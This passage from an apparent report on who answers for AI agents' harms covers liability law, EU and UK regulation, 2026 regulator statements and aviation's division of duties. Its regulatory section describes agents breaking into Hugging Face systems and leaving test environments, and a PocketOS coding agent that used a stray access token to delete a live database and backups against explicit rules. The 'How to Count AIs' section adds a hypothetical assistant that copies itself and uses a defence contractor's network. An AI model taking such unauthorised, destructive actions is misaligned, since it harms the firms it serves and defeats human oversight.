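*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that an agent can neither accept legal liability nor compensate anyone. When an agent "assumes" liability, a person or company must have agreed to bear it, so a liability firebreak is useful only if it identifies that party.

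Tomašev and colleagues suggest several ways to pay for losses. Contracts can make each party liable to its own customer. A party can also put up a bond before taking on a task and lose it if a customer successfully challenges the work. Insurance could cover losses that these measures don't prevent.

A bond pays out no more than the amount deposited, so a €500 bond would do little for a haulier owed €40,000. Under the proposal, the system also treats a task as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching bond. The wholesaler learned of its mistake on Tuesday, five days after the payment. With a three-day limit, the wholesaler would have been too late to claim the bond, and the only automatic consequence would have been a lower reputation score for the agent.

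Within a single company, the liability half of the firebreak achieves little, because the wholesaler would be insuring itself against its own sub-agents. Halting is still useful, for example before an agent pays into a bank account it has never used. But halts have to be fairly rare. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many verification requests start approving them without thinking.

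### Shared by all, held by none

Critics say that dividing responsibility can leave nobody responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates the problem with two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both factories pollute. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) warns that this can produce a bystander effect or a "circle of blame". Both papers treat this overlap as a defect that designers can remove by changing the decision procedure so that two parties are never responsible for the same outcome.

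Supporters of role-based responsibility reply that the objection describes responsibility that is shared without being defined. The factories had the same power over the fish, and nobody had assigned either of them to protect the river. In a chain with defined roles, the vendor is responsible for testing and announcing its update, the administrator for keeping the check turned on, and the head of finance for the limits on what the agent may pay. Each can be asked about their own part and cannot answer by blaming the others.

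This reply is good but incomplete, because safety often depends on overlap. A company may want both an approver and an automatic check, or two approvers, so that either can stop a bad payment. If both fail, both are responsible, just like the factories. Removing every overlap would also remove the backup. People in a chain will therefore still feel some temptation to leave the work to each other, though clear duties may reduce it.

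A harder problem arises even when every post is filled and everyone follows the procedure. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) say a decision has a responsibility vacuum if nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. Suppose an approver at the wholesaler can properly examine 40 payments a day and the agents propose 400. The approver still signs each one, but increasingly relies on a green tick from an automatic check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more checks may make this worse, because the approver spends the same limited time reading ticks instead of invoices.

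Romanchuk and Bondar derive their argument from stated assumptions and use schematic examples, but they provide no measurements. The argument counts against a single named owner at least as much as against a chain. They recommend making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, instead of for each approval. In one IMDA case study that comes close to this, an agent at the software company Dayos handles 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. But Dayos allows this only where it can reverse the agent's mistakes, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with decisions, including payments, that are irreversible or could have serious consequences if wrong.

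Defined roles can prevent the confusion that critics describe, but none of these proposals includes a comparison showing that companies with such chains have fewer agent failures, or repair them faster, than companies with one owner per agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls research on organisational accountability for agents "thin and recent". The case studies in Singapore's framework describe what companies set up but do not test whether the division of duties held when something went wrong.

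## The case for holding the organisation responsible, and what the law requires

The wholesaler owes the haulier €40,000, and paying a different company with a similar name doesn't settle that debt. The haulier can demand its money without proving that anybody was careless, or knowing who switched off the check on near matches or what the vendor's update did. Supporters of organisational responsibility want most harm from agents to be handled this way. They think the organisation that deploys an agent should answer to outsiders for what the agent does, and that how it divides the duties among its staff is its own affair.

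### Why the organisation

The wholesaler keeps the savings from using an agent, so if outsiders bear the losses, the agent looks cheaper than it is. Suppose an agent makes a mistake once in every 100,000 payments, and each mistake costs outsiders €40,000. The expected loss is 40 cents per payment. An extra check would cost 10 cents per payment and catch half the mistakes, which would save outsiders 20 cents. A company will buy the check if it has to cover the losses, but probably won't if it doesn't.

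Liability also affects how much a company uses the agent. Even with the check, mistakes cost outsiders 20 cents per payment. If automation saves the company only 15 cents per payment after the cost of the check, it causes a net loss of 5 cents per payment, but the company will take that into account only if it pays for the mistakes. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that people who pay for harm only when they have been careless have a reason to take care, but no reason to do less of a risky activity.

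A company can also usually pay more than an employee can. Few heads of finance could cover a large loss from their savings, while a company has assets and can buy insurance. But a start-up with €5,000 in the bank can run thousands of agents, so the argument supports requiring companies to carry insurance or prove they have funds, as well as holding them liable.

Finally, the organisation can change the system. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts that developers and deployers don't fully control how agents behave, but its *Data protection and privacy risks* points out that they still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept. An individual owner may decide neither. The head of finance, for example, might have inherited the payments agent from her predecessor.

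This argument works well when several agents cause harm together. When the wholesaler's three agents emptied its account between them, perhaps none of the people in charge of the agents was at fault. The wholesaler still owes forty people their wages, whichever agent spent the money.

Holding the organisation responsible works less well when several organisations are involved. The wholesaler can't repair the vendor's software, and the vendor can't switch the wholesaler's checks back on. Saying that "the organisation" should be responsible doesn't settle which one, and much of the law on agents deals with that question.

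### Three rules that make companies pay

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the wholesaler's van driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the cyclist can sue the wholesaler.

The rule fits agents badly because it requires an employee, or someone in a similar position, to have committed a legal wrong. Software can't commit one, since it isn't a legal person. A court could still find that an employee was careless in setting up or supervising the agent and make the employer pay, or find that the company itself was careless. Either finding is difficult when everybody took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway.

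*Strict liability* covers that case, because the injured party doesn't have to prove carelessness. They must still prove that they suffered harm and that the defendant's product or activity caused it. For products, they must usually prove a defect too. If an agent's records are too poor to prove these things, a strict liability claim can fail, just as a claim based on carelessness can.

*Joint and several liability* applies when more than one party is liable for the same harm. Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to direct its driverless forklifts, and one of them hits a visiting lorry driver, who loses €90,000 in earnings. A court finds both the wholesaler and the software vendor liable. The driver can collect the full €90,000 from either. If the wholesaler pays, it can then claim back the vendor's share. If the vendor is bankrupt, the driver still gets the money and the wholesaler bears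 the whole loss.

Under the rule, injured people don't have to work out who contributed what, which would be difficult in a long chain of agents. The rule can be harsh on a company that was 5% at fault but is the only one with money, so many American states limit it.

#### How strict should liability be?

A proposal from Harvard would sort AI agents much as old English law sorted animals. English judges divided animals into dangerous species, such as tigers and elephants, and tame ones, such as dogs and horses. Anyone who kept an animal of a dangerous species was strictly liable for the injuries it caused, even if that particular animal was gentle. In 1957 a judge held a circus strictly liable after an elephant, frightened by a small dog, caused injuries at a fairground booth, although he thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow. The keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only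 if they knew that the animal had a dangerous habit.

Under such a scheme, an agent that can move money or operate machinery without approval might be classed with elephants, and one that drafts letters with dogs. Even if the payments agent counted as tame, the rule about known habits would make the wholesaler strictly liable for confusing suppliers' names once the warnings about near matches gave the wholesaler notice that the agent tended to make that kind of mistake.

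The first difficulty is that the rule about known habits, like any rule that bases duties on knowledge, gives companies a reason not to read the warnings they receive. The second is that an agent's category can change, unlike a dog's species. An administrator can turn a letter-writing agent into one that pays invoices by connecting it to the bank, so a company would have to reclassify its agents whenever their tools or permissions changed.

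### What EU law requires

#### The AI Act's human overseers

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring named people. Article 26 covers deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

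These rules probably don't cover the wholesaler's payments agent, but they would cover an agent that screens applicants for its warehouse jobs. The wholesaler would then need competent people to oversee that agent, and they could work in shifts or divide the task. Article 26 doesn't require a single owner for each agent, and it doesn't make the overseers answerable to rejected applicants. If the wholesaler fails in these duties, the wholesaler itself can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

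The article also expressly lets deployers organise their own resources and activities when they arrange oversight. This is close to the view that an organisation should decide for itself how to assign internal duties, but a company would break the law if it assigned oversight to an untrained junior with no power to stop the agent.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

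#### The new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and states that software, including AI, is a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive deals with compensation and doesn't require anyone to name an owner. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

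Several of its rules seem well suited to agents. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from its own later updates, so the vendor couldn't defend itself by showing that the software was sound when it was sold. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a defendant refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several.

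The haulier waiting for its money could not claim under the directive, though. Only individuals can claim, such as the lorry driver hit by the forklift, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes purely financial losses, and also property and data that people use only for work.

The directive also mainly applies to companies that make an agent, so national law will usually govern the liability of a deployer that hasn't modified the agent. The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025.

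### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a company could deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduction.

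Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to a little over C$800.

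The tribunal didn't have to identify an employee at fault. It found that the airline had been careless, so it didn't rely on strict liability. The decision has limited authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that only gave information. An agent that changed a booking or issued a refund against the company's written instructions would be a harder case.

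### A chain with a lead party

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a human watching the road. It divides duties among several parties and gives a company the main responsibility.

| Party | Main duties | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer | Make sure that the vehicle drives safely and legally, and continues to do so after updates | The authorities can fine it, order it to act, or withdraw the authorisation |
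| Licensed operator, for journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them | The authorities can fine it or take action against its licence |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is able to drive it | Take over when the vehicle requests it, and see to matters such as insurance | The user isn't guilty of driving offences while the vehicle drives itself, but is responsible again once the time for taking over has run out |

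The user's immunity directly addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the police can't prosecute the person in the driver's seat, and the authorities take the matter up with the self-driving entity instead. The Act also requires the vehicle to give enough warning before it hands control back, so that the person has time to take over before becoming responsible for the driving.

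The authorities will authorise a vehicle only if the entity behind it is of good repute, is financially sound and can meet its obligations. This partly addresses the problem of the start-up that has €5,000 in the bank. An injured person doesn't have to sue the entity, because under an earlier law from 2018 the vehicle's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable.

Even under this scheme, the Act provides for a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information the company gives to the authorities, and who can be prosecuted if that information is false or incomplete. This responsibility is much narrower than answering for everything a vehicle does, and it covers something a person can control.

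Nobody yet knows how well the chain will work. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The chain also depends on an authority that can keep a vehicle off the road until a company accepts the duties, and no such authority exists for a payments agent.

### What regulators said in autumn 2026

#### The Federal Trade Commission and "rogue" agents

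In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after OpenAI had failed to isolate them properly. On 25 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke about such incidents at a Reuters event in Austin. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to language that treats agents as if they were people, because companies could use it to avoid liability for results they had caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

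*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies had described a system as escaping human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

Brinsa, a consultant, describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, along with the backups stored beside it. The deletion took about nine seconds and broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given the agent.

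Ferguson's conclusion can still hold in this example, but it needs a different reason. The agent disobeyed its instructions but stayed within its access. Somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system deleted the data without requiring confirmation. Companies control what an agent can reach even when they can't be sure what it will do. But PocketOS was also the main victim, so the incident doesn't settle how it should have shared the loss with the cloud provider and the makers of the agent and the model.

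The speech didn't change the law, and Ferguson's record suggests he wouldn't hold developers liable for everything their products do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought the maker of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in August that the agency had cut back cases about what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that made false claims about such products.

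The FTC has nevertheless opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Zweifel-Keegan says the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, which permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs would identify individuals, but the FTC would use them in a case against the company.

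Other American laws are harder to apply. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who *intentionally* gains access to a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors may find that no human intended the break-in and be unable to prove that a company did. Rules based on carelessness or causation don't require proof of intent.

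#### The UK regulator

On 8 October the ICO announced that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO added that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent run its campaigns. The ICO wants organisations to have evidence of how their suppliers' systems work rather than rely on contractual assurances alone.

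UK data protection law divides responsibility between organisations according to what each one decides. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal information, and the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as the main decision makers. Two organisations that decide the why and how together are joint controllers. A *processor* handles the information on a controller's behalf. If the wholesaler tells a vendor's agent to pay its self-employed drivers, the wholesaler is normally the controller and the vendor a processor. If the vendor also keeps the drivers' details to train its next model, it is probably a controller for that use.

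Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent chooses for itself which outside services to consult, because those services may belong to companies the wholesaler has never heard of. The ICO is sure that some organisation is responsible, but it hasn't settled how the roles of controller and processor apply here. It opened a call for evidence on the same day, 8 October, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence in it. Five concern accountability, including what developers should tell deployers so that everyone knows who is a controller and who is a processor.

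American commentators find similar gaps. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in the liability rules for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

Data protection law also has a named role that works differently from an agent's owner. Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them and monitors their compliance. The officer isn't personally liable if the organisation breaks the law, and the organisation may not punish the officer for doing the job. Lawmakers wanted somebody who could report problems safely, which is difficult for a person who will be blamed for them.

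### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, argues that when an AI agent causes harm, holding the right person or company responsible won't be enough, though regulators assume it will. The article separates two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must tie accounts to identified customers. *Thick identity* distinguishes the agents from one another as lasting actors, each with stable, coherent goals.

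The article opens with a story set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models and consult a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the household has been using the network of a nearby defence contractor. Some of the AI agents shut down months ago, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

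Thin identity would connect that approval to a person or company. Without it, a court can't start to decide who should pay, or might pick the principal of a different agent. Every claim against a human depends on thin identity, though the principal it identifies may turn out not to be liable.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think holding principals responsible isn't enough, because principals can't fully control their agents. An agent makes countless decisions that no human reviews. Its goals emerge from its training, instructions and memory, and may differ from what its maker and its user want. The householder had only a vague idea of what was happening, and a larger fine wouldn't have changed that. So the article proposes that the law should also reward and punish agents directly, for example by taking away money they need. A penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the one that misbehaved,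 which requires thick identity. The argument requires agents to pursue goals competently enough to avoid what would frustrate those goals, but they don't have to be conscious.

The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate traceable to the human owners, which would provide thin identity. Thick identity is meant to develop by itself, because agents that control an A-corp's money would want to share it only with agents that have the same goals. Each A-corp should therefore gradually start to behave like a single actor.

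A company that can't control its agents can still use fewer of them or give them less access, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so. The householder couldn't supervise seventeen copies of the assistant, but the firm that sold it could have limited what the copies were allowed to connect to. The case for punishing agents directly is stronger where the possible harm exceeds what any principal could pay, because extra liability then wouldn't change the principal's behaviour.

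A-corps might also leave injured people with less compensation. An A-corp's owners would be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise an injured person could presumably collect only what the A-corp owned, which might be very little. Lawmakers would need to require A-corps to have enough capital or insurance to pay claims, as they do for self-driving vehicles in Britain.

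### Who inside the company would act?

The main objection to organisational responsibility is that a company acts only through its staff, and company liability may not give any of them a reason to act. The administrator who cleared the backlog solved a problem that the whole department could see. The resulting loss came later, and the company paid for it. If the loss was small compared with the company's turnover, perhaps nobody's pay or prospects suffered. Britain introduced its senior managers regime for banks partly because executives had avoided blame in a similar way.

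Supporters reply that a company which has to pay for a loss will look for the people who can prevent the next one, and will usually know better than a legislator who they are. It can change their duties, budgets and bonuses, or decide that the solution is a spending limit in the software and that extra duties would not help. A law that required one named person per agent might only produce a list of junior staff. Insurers also add some pressure if they ask how a company supervises its agents before setting the premium.

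This reply assumes that the losses reach the company, and often they won't. A recruitment agent might wrongly reject a few hundred applicants, most of whom will never learn why or sue. A company might be close to bankruptcy, or its managers might expect to leave before the claims arrive. In these cases the threat of paying compensation has little effect, and lawmakers have more reason to require particular people inside the company to do particular things. The AI Act, for example, requires deployers of recruitment systems to have competent overseers in place whether or not any applicant complains.

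## How aviation divides responsibility

Airlines usually have to compensate injured passengers, but regulators define the important posts for preventing accidents, set out what each holder is responsible for, and license many of the holders individually. People who want responsibility for AI agents divided among roles often cite aviation and the licensed shift staff of nuclear plants. Supporters of a named owner can cite aviation too, because every flight has a pilot in command.

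A scheduled evening flight from Chicago to Boston operates under American rules. European rules are broadly similar, with one exception concerning dispatchers.

### The aircraft and the airline

The company that designed an aircraft holds its *type certificate*, which is the design approval issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The company must supply maintenance instructions and report certain kinds of failure to the FAA, even long after it has sold the aircraft. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the company's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf.

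The FAA also certifies the airline and licenses its pilots, mechanics and dispatchers. *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), makes the airline responsible for operational control, the authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. If the airline knows of a hazard, such as an unsafe runway, it must restrict or suspend its flights until the danger has passed.

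Inside the airline, one person answers for overall safety. Under eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, this *accountable executive* must have final authority over the airline's operations and control the money and staff needed for them. The executive signs the safety policy, reviews the airline's performance against it and orders improvements. Other managers run the system day to day, but the executive keeps ultimate responsibility. The rule is well designed because it ensures that the person in this post has the power to fix problems. However, the executive is far removed from the Boston flight and probably doesn't know about it.

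After mechanics work on an airliner, it can't leave until an authorised mechanic signs an airworthiness release. The signature certifies that the work followed the airline's manual and that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly. If a mistake could endanger the aircraft, as with work on the flight controls, federal rules require an inspection by someone who didn't do the work. A station manager can't overrule the inspector to get the aircraft out on time.

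### Two people to send a flight, one to stop it

The dispatcher works at the airline's operations centre and shares legal responsibility for the flight before departure. The two sides reach agreement in a fixed order:

1. The dispatcher plans the route and the fuel, taking account of the weather and any known defects in the aircraft.
2. The pilot in command reviews the plan and can ask for changes, such as more fuel in case of thunderstorms near Boston.
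3. Both sign the dispatch release. eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign only if they both believe that the flight can operate safely.
4. The dispatcher follows the flight's progress and sends the crew any information they need for safety.

If either the pilot in command or the dispatcher thinks the flight can't go safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or change the plan. A flight therefore departs only if both agree that it's safe. Each has to form a separate judgement and sign it, so neither can later claim to have left the decision to the other. This addresses a concern of some critics of shared responsibility, who want to remove such overlaps because each person can blame the other.

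The rules also limit delegation. A dispatcher may let someone else sign the release for a particular flight, but can't delegate the authority to dispatch. On charter flights, the airline's director of operations shares responsibility with the pilot. eCFR's Subpart T lets the director delegate the work but not the responsibility.

European airlines employ dispatchers too, but European law doesn't make them jointly responsible for each flight. Since European airlines also have very good safety records, the joint signature can't be essential. It may still be useful as a check on a pilot who is tired or in a hurry.

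A second person can add pressure as well as caution. In January 2000, the crew of an Alaska Airlines jet with a jammed stabiliser talked to the airline's staff about whether to divert. The jet then crashed off California, killing all 88 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, asked the FAA to instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

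### One person decides in the air

Responsibility for the departure is joint until the aircraft starts to move under its own power. From then until it comes to rest in Boston, the pilot in command is directly responsible for its operation and has the final say, under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The pilot has authority over the rest of the crew, including specialists whose jobs the pilot isn't qualified to do.

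In an emergency that requires an immediate decision, the pilot may break any operating rule to the extent that safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency, say from a weather report that the crew hasn't seen, must tell the pilot, find out what the pilot has decided and have the decision recorded. The dispatcher may declare an emergency and take whatever action they consider necessary only if they can't reach the pilot. FAA (2010) confirmed in a letter that a dispatcher can't declare an emergency against the pilot's judgement.

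The two phases probably differ because a disagreement on the ground delays the flight, while one in the air could use up the time the crew has to save the aircraft. The pilot can also notice things that the dispatcher can't, such as smoke in the cabin or an odd vibration.

Anyone who uses emergency authority must keep air traffic control and the dispatch centre informed. Whoever declared the emergency must also send the FAA a written report of any departure from the rules, within ten days of the emergency for dispatchers and within ten days of returning to base for pilots.

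### How controllers hand over a flight

Several air traffic controllers will handle the flight in turn, each responsible for one block of airspace. In the United States the FAA employs most of them, so the regulator is also a link in the chain. *Transfer of Control* describes the basic principle, which is that only one control unit has charge of a flight at any time. The handover from one controller to the next goes as follows, according to FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* and FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*:

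1. Before the aircraft reaches the boundary, the first controller offers it to the second, giving its position, identity and altitude and any restrictions on it.
2. The second controller checks that the aircraft on the screen is the one on offer, sets any conditions for entry and accepts it. Acceptance can be spoken, with the words "radar contact", or entered in the computer.
3. The first controller deals with any remaining conflicts with other traffic and tells the pilot to change radio frequency.
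4. The second controller takes control when the aircraft crosses the boundary, unless the two have agreed on another point.

The second controller must accept the handover explicitly. The first controller must complete the handover before the aircraft enters the next block of airspace, or else keep it out. The pilot may briefly be talking to the second controller while still in the first one's airspace. During that time, neither controller should change the aircraft's course without the other's agreement.

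Controllers also hand over to each other at the end of a shift. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) sets out a step-by-step procedure. The incoming controller studies the traffic, listens to a briefing and says aloud that they have taken over. The outgoing controller stays for a while to check that nothing was missed. A similar FAA order, for the specialists who brief pilots, makes the outgoing and incoming specialists equally responsible for a complete and accurate handover briefing.

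The table shows who decides at each stage.

| Decision | Who makes it | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Return the aircraft to service after critical work | Authorised mechanic | A separate inspector's |
| Send the flight | Pilot in command and dispatcher | Each other's |
| Conduct the flight, including in an emergency | Pilot in command | Nobody's |
| Keep aircraft apart within one block of airspace | The controller in charge of it | Nobody's |
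| Move the flight into the next block | The controller who has it | The next controller's |

Responsibility for the Boston flight is spread over a manufacturer, an airline and a government agency, but many of the posts have one identifiable holder at any moment. The rules require two people to agree mostly when the aircraft passes from one phase or person to another. Between those points, one person decides. Aviation's example therefore supports naming individuals, but each holds a post for a limited time, and nobody answers for everything the aircraft does from design to scrapping.

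### When a machine overrules the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS in case a controller fails to keep two of them apart. It picks up radio signals from nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. At cruising height, it gives the crew a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

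Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller has ordered the opposite, unless obeying it would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, quoted this rule in a bulletin for pilots and controllers. The advisory takes priority because the controller can't see the other crew's TCAS instructions. If one crew obeys the controller and the other obeys TCAS, they may steer into each other.

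Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, an American controller must not contradict the advisory and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others. The controller becomes responsible again when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude. The pilot remains in command throughout and answers for any decision to ignore the advisory.

### Slower problems and the safety management system

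Most faults leave more time. If a warning light flickers on the way to Boston, the pilot in command must make sure it goes into the aircraft's maintenance log. The pilot of the next flight must then find out what mechanics have done about each entry, so information passes between the two crews even if they never meet.

The airline handles wider hazards through its *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding risks and checking that the remedies work. Suppose several crews report that a new taxiway sign in Boston is confusing. eCFR's Part 5 requires the airline to analyse the hazard, assess the risk, and, before introducing a remedy, judge whether it would make the risk acceptable. The airline must say in advance which levels of management may accept a risk. It must also tell anyone else who could remove the hazard, such as the airport, which could change the sign. The accountable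 executive reviews the results.

American airlines had to bring their systems up to the current standard by May 2025. Smaller operators that already existed when the rules changed have until May 2027. An operator whose only pilot does all the safety work doesn't need a confidential reporting system.

#### Why reports get some protection

A mechanic may be the only person who knows that a badly drawn diagram led her to fit a part the wrong way round. If reporting this would get her fired, she will probably correct the part quietly, and the next mechanic will make the same mistake. Airlines must therefore let employees report hazards and incidents in confidence, without fear of reprisal.

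The protection has limits, because the airline must also define unacceptable behaviour and the grounds for discipline. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, sets more detailed limits. NASA removes the names from reports and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA normally waives the penalty for a person who broke a rule if they did so inadvertently, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The EU adopted similar principles in 2014, excluding gross negligence and wilful violations.

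Some careless people will escape penalties under these reporting schemes. Regulators accept this because they learn about hazards that they might otherwise discover only after an accident. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people clearly trust the system enough to use it. It's much harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented.

Accident investigators also work separately from the people who decide on punishment. German law makes prevention the sole purpose of an air accident investigation, and the Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final report Tu-154M/A319*, on a 2005 incident near Zurich, opens with a similar statement. American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from an investigator who isn't building a case against them. Investigators can also look into causes that aren't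 crimes, such as two manuals that contradict each other. Prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to make their own case.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died, many of them Russian schoolchildren. The air traffic control centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last two minutes before the collision from the flight recorders and radio traffic.

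| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who start trying to phone Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues an instruction to climb to the Tupolev and an instruction to descend to the Boeing |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
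| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear the message |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

#### Five jobs, one controller

On paper, Zurich had divided the work sensibly: one controller handled the radar, another planned the traffic, and a supervisor and a system manager were on duty until about 21:00 UTC (23:00 in Zurich). That night the second controller went to rest at about 21:15 UTC, as managers had allowed for years when traffic was light. The remaining controller then had to do the radar work, the planning and part of the supervisor's job. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, using a second screen and a different radio frequency. He thought he had taken over from the system manager as well, because nobody had told him that a system manager was still there.

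Technicians' work on the computers that night had disabled the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres and the visual collision alarm, and the controller didn't know the alarm was off. Karlsruhe called eleven times without getting through. Its controllers could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they couldn't reach him. The American rule for dispatchers is better on this point because it covers cases where the pilot doesn't answer.

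#### The missing priority rule

Different documents gave different guidance on whether the Tupolev's crew should have obeyed the controller or TCAS. In 1997, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had sent governments training objectives that advised pilots to follow TCAS. ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's instructions and keeping a lookout as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew's rules did prohibit manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but they gave no clear direction for when the controller had ordered such a manoeuvre.

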